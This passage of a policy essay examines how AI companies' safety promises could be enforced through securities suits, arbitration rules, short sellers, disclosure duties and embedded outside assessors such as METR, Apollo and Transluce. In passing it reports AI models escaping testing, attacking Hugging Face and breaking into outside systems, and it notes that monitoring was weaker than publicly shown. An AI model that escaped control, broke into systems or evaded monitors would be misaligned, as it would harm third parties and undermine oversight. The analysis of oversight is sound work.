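US law also lets investors sue a company that misled them. They need no minimum stake, whereas stockholders need $2 million of shares to sue a listed company over the balancing requirement. Lawyers bring these cases for a share of the winnings. *SpaceXs IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize*, by Labaton, a law firm that represents investors, says class-action settlements returned $3.7 billion to investors in 2024, compared with $345 million from SEC enforcement.

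Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, investors must prove that:

- the company said something false or misleading
- a reasonable investor would have considered it important
- the company knew it was misleading or was reckless about the truth
- they relied on it when they traded, which courts usually presume if the shares trade in an efficient market
- they lost money when the truth came out

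Investors usually can't sue successfully over a broken mission statement because such statements are too vague to be false. Hewlett-Packard promoted its code of ethics while its chief executive, Mark Hurd, was breaking it. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by investors because such a code is "inherently aspirational". A judge would probably treat a promise to develop AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity" the same way. A company that said outsiders had tested a model for 30 days, when they had tested it for five, would be much easier to sue.

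Litigation over BP's 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill shows that investors' ability to sue as a class can depend on how their losses are measured. Before the explosion, BP had described specific reforms to its safety procedures, and a judge in Houston let investors sue over some of those statements. But he refused to let people who bought shares before the spill sue as a class, because they had no acceptable way to calculate their losses together. People who bought afterwards could sue as a class over BP's alleged understatement of how fast the oil was leaking, and BP settled with them for $175 million in 2016.

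A public share sale lets investors sue more easily and for more money. If a registration statement contains an important falsehood, section 11 of the Securities Act lets people who bought shares in the offering sue without proving that the company intended to mislead them. If a false safety claim came to light and Anthropic's shares fell to $73, $10 below the offering price, buyers of the 1.127 billion shares on offer could seek up to $11.27 billion. The company could reduce that by proving that something else caused part of the fall, but the maximum is several times the $2.5 billion needed to deter the early release in the earlier example.

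Companies protect themselves from investor claims by warning of risks in advance. Anthropic's filing includes about 90 pages of warnings and mentions "existential risk to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The filing also discloses a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and models that escaped testing, according to Almazora's *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (2026). An investor who bought shares after reading that models had escaped can hardly claim that the company hid it. But the warnings have to be accurate. Secretariat's *Trends in AI Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026) describes suits that accuse companies of presenting AI problems as hypothetical after they had occurred.

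A company can defeat investors' claims by honestly warning them of a risk, even if it does nothing to make its model safer. For example, it could announce that it had stopped testing its models, and it would then owe nothing to people who invested after the announcement.

Investors do not yet appear to have sued OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX over a statement about safety or mission. The consultancy CRA (2026) counts 87 securities suits related to AI, but prominent recent ones concern money. Oracle's investors sued over its spending on AI infrastructure, according to The D&O Diary's *Oracle Hit with Massive AI Infrastructure Related Securities Suit* (2026). Investors in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, sued over delays to data centres. Anthropic has only just listed its shares, and OpenAI has not listed. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reports that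 a coalition of states began investigating OpenAI's user safety and data practices just after it applied confidentially in June to sell shares. Once a company is listed, news of such an investigation can lower its share price and lead investors to sue.

### How a company can close the courts

Until it dropped its objection in September 2025, the SEC effectively prevented companies from going public with rules that forced stockholders into private arbitration. SpaceX, which had bought Musk's xAI, went public with such rules in June 2026.

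In Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026), Mohsen Manesh, a law professor at the University of Oregon, explains how SpaceX's bylaws handle stockholder disputes. The bylaws send every dispute to the Texas Business Court. That court has to turn away claims under the Securities Exchange Act, including Rule 10b-5 claims, because only federal courts can hear them. The bylaws then send those claims to arbitration, and they ban class actions both there and in the Texas court.

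The ban on collective claims matters more than the arbitration requirement. Suppose a false statement costs 500,000 stockholders $10,000 each, or $5 billion. If a case costs $20 million, no stockholder who lost $10,000 will bring one alone, and even a pension fund that lost $15 million would do better to accept the loss. Stockholders can still sue directors on the company's behalf, but only if they hold 3% of the shares, worth roughly $53 billion according to Lowndes' *What SpaceX's Record IPO Means for Shareholder Disputes*.

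Courts have not yet decided whether these rules are valid. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026) lists eight open questions, including whether someone who buys shares on an exchange has agreed to the bylaws, and whether a ban on class actions is valid without an arbitration clause.

Companies incorporated in Delaware, such as Anthropic, have less room to copy SpaceX. A 2025 amendment to Delaware's corporation law requires companies' forum rules to let stockholders bring certain claims in at least one Delaware court. Gavril and Tsui, in *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses*, argue that the amendment does not protect securities claims, because people can bring those after selling their shares and so do not sue as stockholders. They also argue that federal arbitration law would override a state ban. Their firm, Freshfields,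 is named on the cover of Anthropic's share filing. *Rebuttal to “Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses”*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that Delaware lawyers have consistently read the amendment as a ban on forced arbitration. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026) reports that some investors have asked both companies to stay in the state. A company that wanted its promises to be credible could go further and write into its certificate of incorporation that investors may always sue as a class.

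### Short sellers as investigators

A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. Someone who sells $200 million of borrowed shares makes $10 million before costs if the price falls by 5%. That profit can pay for a long investigation, and the short seller does not need legal standing or a court ruling to earn it.

Some short sellers have found serious frauds. In 2020 Hindenburg Research revealed that the truck maker Nikola had filmed a prototype rolling down a hill to make it look as though it could drive. Short sellers also spent years questioning the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company. Germany's financial regulator responded in 2019 by temporarily banning new short sales of Wirecard's shares. The company collapsed the next year after admitting that €1.9 billion was probably missing.

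Investors cared about these lies because they concerned products and money. A broken safety promise may not lower the share price. If a company skipped its tests and launched two months before a rival, investors might welcome the news, and a short seller who exposed it would lose money. Short sellers therefore have an incentive to expose only breaches likely to lead to lawsuits, lost customers or regulation. They can also profit by exaggerating, and they have no reason to stay involved after buying the shares back. Like other paid enforcers, they may gain more by waiting for an accident.

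Short sellers would have more to investigate if companies made more precise claims. In a letter described by Encode, campaigners asked SpaceX to tell investors whether xAI would keep developing advanced models and, if so, to publish a safety and governance plan. Short sellers could check a detailed plan, and investors could sue over it if it proved false.

### Who gets the money

Of the five arrangements in the table, only liability insurance pays members of the public, and only for harm that a court can value. The others protect or reward investors. When investors win a securities suit, part of the cost falls on the company's current stockholders, and people endangered by an untested model receive nothing. Harms that nobody can measure, such as a slow loss of human control over important decisions, would not trigger any of these payments.

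Contracts can redirect some of the cash, as the windfall clause would have redirected profits, but they still need an event that a verifier can confirm. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else. He proposes that AI companies publish a second prospectus for the public.

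## How outsiders find out that a promise has been broken

A second prospectus, written for the public, would still contain only what the company chose to put in it. Most of the evidence outsiders have now has the same weakness. The table lists the main sources, apart from employees who report misconduct.

| Source | What it can reveal | Who controls the contents | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit report | The board's goals and its own measures of progress | The board | Stockholders, unless the company publishes it |
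| OpenAI's mission report | Progress toward the mission | The company | The public |
| Securities filings | Ownership, control, finances and risks to investors | The company, under SEC rules | The public |
| Inspection of records | Board minutes and papers | The company, or a judge if it refuses | The stockholder who asked, often in confidence |
| Court discovery | Private notes, messages and testimony | The judge | The parties, and the public if it comes out at trial |
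| Outside assessment | Models, tests and monitoring records | The company, by contract | The assessor, and the public after any redactions |

### What companies have to report

A Delaware public benefit corporation must send its stockholders a statement about its public benefit at least every two years. Section 366 of the state's corporation law requires the statement to cover the board's objectives, the standards it adopted to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company met the objectives. Because the board chooses both the objectives and the standards, an AI company could count the charities that use its model and report excellent progress without mentioning that it skipped a safety test.

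Delaware does not require the company to publish the statement or have anyone check it, although a company can promise both in its certificate or bylaws. States that follow the model benefit corporation law usually require an annual public report that uses a third party's standard. But when the law professor J. Haskell Murray looked for these reports in 2015, fewer than one in ten of the companies he examined had produced one.

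In September 2026, Not For Private Gain listed eight topics that OpenAI should cover in its first annual mission report, which its agreement with California requires and which it had not yet published. The most useful requests are for facts that someone could check or compare from year to year. The group asked for the contract wording that defines "safety and security", each time the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had delayed a model, and figures for the committee's money and staff. It also asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon and whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyer.

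Companies have less room to exaggerate good news in securities filings, because investors can sue over false statements. Anthropic must now file annual and quarterly reports and announce certain major events within four business days. Filings can also show how far a company intends to go for its mission. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's share filing that the company would accept outside evaluators even if other companies didn't, but would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too.

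Whether a company must disclose something usually depends on whether investors would care. If a company skips a safety test and the model sells well, its lawyers may decide that there is nothing to disclose.

### What stockholders and litigants can demand

Under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, anyone who owns even one share of a company can ask to inspect its records. A stockholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing needs some credible evidence that it may have happened, but does not have to prove it. A campaign group that could not afford the $2 million stake needed to sue Anthropic's directors could still ask for the board's minutes if it held one share. It would have to convince a judge that it was asking as a stockholder and not just as a campaigner, and the company could insist that it keep the records confidential.

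In 2025, Delaware narrowed this right mainly to formal records, such as minutes, board papers and directors' answers to questions about their independence. It seldom covers emails. Minutes can help show that directors never discussed a danger, but they are less useful for finding out what the staff did. OpenAI's employees decided in June 2026 that they did not need to stop the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. If nobody told the board, its minutes would not mention that decision.

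Court discovery reveals much more. Musk's lawyers obtained documents about OpenAI that had little to do with his donations. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the documents showed that Sam Altman held personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. The largest, about $1.7 billion, was in Helion Energy, a fusion company that was negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. A House committee is investigating, and ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to look into Altman's dealings.

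A plaintiff must usually describe a plausible breach before a judge allows discovery, and in securities cases discovery normally doesn't begin until the judge has refused to dismiss the suit. Someone who suspects that a company skipped a test may therefore need the test records before the lawsuit can force the company to produce them. Judges can also keep documents secret, and a settlement may end the case before anyone reads them in open court.

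On 14 October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents and safeguards from OpenAI and Anthropic, which it could do without suing them. But a company may not answer such a demand fully, and California alleges that OpenAI did not fully answer one from the state.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outsiders also cannot answer every question from documents. Someone has to examine the model and the monitor to find out whether the model deceives its developers, or whether the monitor would detect it.

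In his September 2026 essay calling for a slowdown, Dario Amodei also proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would report incidents and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once. Altman promised the same for OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

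OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months, with some unreleased models, training data and monitoring records; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some |
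| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a separate test of OpenAI's monitors may follow |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and many test transcripts; one public report |

Transluce has less access than Altman promised, and it writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how much the refusals mattered.

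In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo has a list of OpenAI-approved employees, and if anyone else approaches its team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule is likely to deter employees with complaints. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

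OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI will not confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to similar redactions, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a large gap because the models that attacked Hugging Face included one that OpenAI had not released.

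If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI, it goes first to its contact there, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also go to the committee directly. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and can screen them for conflicts of interest. OpenAI's protocols for the programme also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI pays for the computing.

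Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's pilot looks much like contract work for OpenAI. The pilot may well make the models safer, but a public enforcer will learn less from it.

Transluce's published terms contain no rule on ending the pilot early. OpenAI has little need for one, because it supplies the devices, the workspace and the access, and could end the programme by letting the pilots run out and not starting new ones. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not agreed on the details.

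### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement gives outsiders more access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The team's six members have company equipment and desks. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

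METR had reviewed Anthropic's work before, on weaker terms. In the 186-page *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that estimate for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

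The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

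The internal version also included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much, and still cannot see those examples.

METR got a closer look for its next assessment, but the public saw less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about what even the full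 evidence meant.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An enforcer would want to know whether a company had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. But a judge could do little with a finding that this was only plausible, particularly if the evidence behind it were secret.

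Outside review can also lead a company to find its own mistakes. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. Later, while gathering material for METR, it found transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found no other incidents as serious.

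### Auditors under the White House accord

More companies will soon have outside assessors. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline. The agreement carries out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

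An audit helps an outside enforcer only if the enforcer can read it. Anthropic describes the pledge as one to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators", which does not specify who receives the findings. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four pilots as a way of keeping its commitments under the accord. If such pilots count toward those commitments, each pilot's contract determines who receives the findings. Transluce will give its complete findings to the SSC and a redacted version to the public. Its published terms do not include a full copy for the attorneys general or stockholders.

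### Joining information to power

METR's reviewers learned something about Anthropic's monitoring that the public could not see, but they could only publish their opinion. A stockholder with $2 million of shares could have sued the directors, but would have had to rely on the public version. Parties with standing to sue often lack the information available to assessors, who have no power to enforce the promise themselves.

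The earlier example, in which a company gains $500 million by releasing early, shows how much this separation costs. The probabilities below are invented.

| Who acts | Chance of detecting the breach | Chance that someone then sues and wins | Loss needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assessor who can neither sue nor tell anyone who can | 90% | 0% | No loss is large enough |
| A stockholder without inside information | 5% | 40% | $25 billion |
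| A stockholder who receives the assessor's findings | 90% | 40% | $1.39 billion |

Publishing a report can inform people who have the power to enforce the promise, but only if the report comes out in time and the redactions leave enough detail to support a claim. The SSC is better placed to act, since it will receive Transluce's full findings and can halt a release. But if it ignored a bad report, the attorneys general might never find out about the report.

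US law already requires auditors to report some illegal acts to the regulator if the company does not. If the auditor of a listed company finds an illegal act that materially affects the accounts, and neither management nor the board deals with it properly, the auditor must report this to the board. The company then has one business day to inform the SEC. If it does not, the auditor must send its report to the SEC.

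An AI company could adopt something similar by contract. It would publish specific claims about a model, such as a claim that its monitors covered every internal test. The assessor would mark each claim as confirmed, contradicted or impossible to check. Any result except "confirmed" would go to the named enforcers and the attorney general within two days. Each enforcer could then take the company to arbitration, which would delay the model's release until the ruling.

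Apollo Research has proposed assessments to confirm or refute a developer's safety claims. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that assessments "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in decisions. The findings would carry more weight if outsiders had a right to sue.

An enforcer should be able to act when a claim is impossible to check, because otherwise the company could avoid a bad finding by refusing access. The company could still keep a secret, but it would have to justify the secret to an arbitrator before releasing the model.

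Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies rarely make standardised claims that anyone can cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. She worries that people talk about auditing as if the science were more advanced than it is. This is a good reason to start by checking claims about what the company did, such as whether it ran a test or switched on a monitor, and to assess whether a model is safe later.

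An assessor's adverse finding should open a case for an arbitrator to decide, because even a fairly accurate assessor may often be wrong when it reports a breach. Suppose that 5 in every 100 releases involve a real breach, and that an assessor catches 90% of breaches but wrongly flags 5% of the other releases. On average, the assessor will report 4.5 real breaches and 4.75 false ones per 100 releases, so more than half of its adverse findings will be wrong.

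### Secrecy, security and dependence

Companies can reasonably keep some evidence from the public. Details of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research could help a competitor do the same, which might cost Anthropic money and make a race between AI companies more dangerous. But an arbitrator can read such evidence in private and announce only which promise the company broke. If the enforcer is a competitor, its lawyers can see the evidence if they agree not to share it with their client, as courts often require in patent and antitrust cases.

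Security is a harder objection, because each additional person with access to a model is another person a thief could bribe or hack. On-site equipment reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. Attackers could also learn from a report that a monitor misses a certain trick, and then use that trick. The enforcers could be told about the flaw immediately and ask for the release to be delayed, while the details stayed secret until the company had fixed it.

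Assessors also depend on the companies they assess. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that such ties would disqualify an accountant from an audit. He adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it.

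METR's published work suggests that it is willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of AI automating research and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it said the report's own evidence was inadequate and based its agreement on evidence from elsewhere.

Refusing payment does not answer Gyges's point about authority, which is harder to address. METR (2026) evaluated the model Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could also edit the text before METR approved it. An assessor that offends a company may lose the access it needs to assess anything.

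Funding is also a problem. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up independent evaluation, but Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has settled how to fund such work. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has its own reasons not to frighten those businesses.

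If enforcers could sue over an adverse finding, the company would have more reason to pick a lenient assessor, because a strict one's findings could stop a release. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the real figure was higher. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

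The enforcers in the sample contract clause could copy Gujarat's approach by drawing a tester at random and paying a second group to repeat part of the work. They already keep the list of approved testers and have a fund that the company does not control. But Gujarat had many auditors to choose from, and those auditors only had to measure smoke. Only a few groups can assess the most advanced AI models, and METR, one of the best known, already works with both OpenAI and Anthropic.
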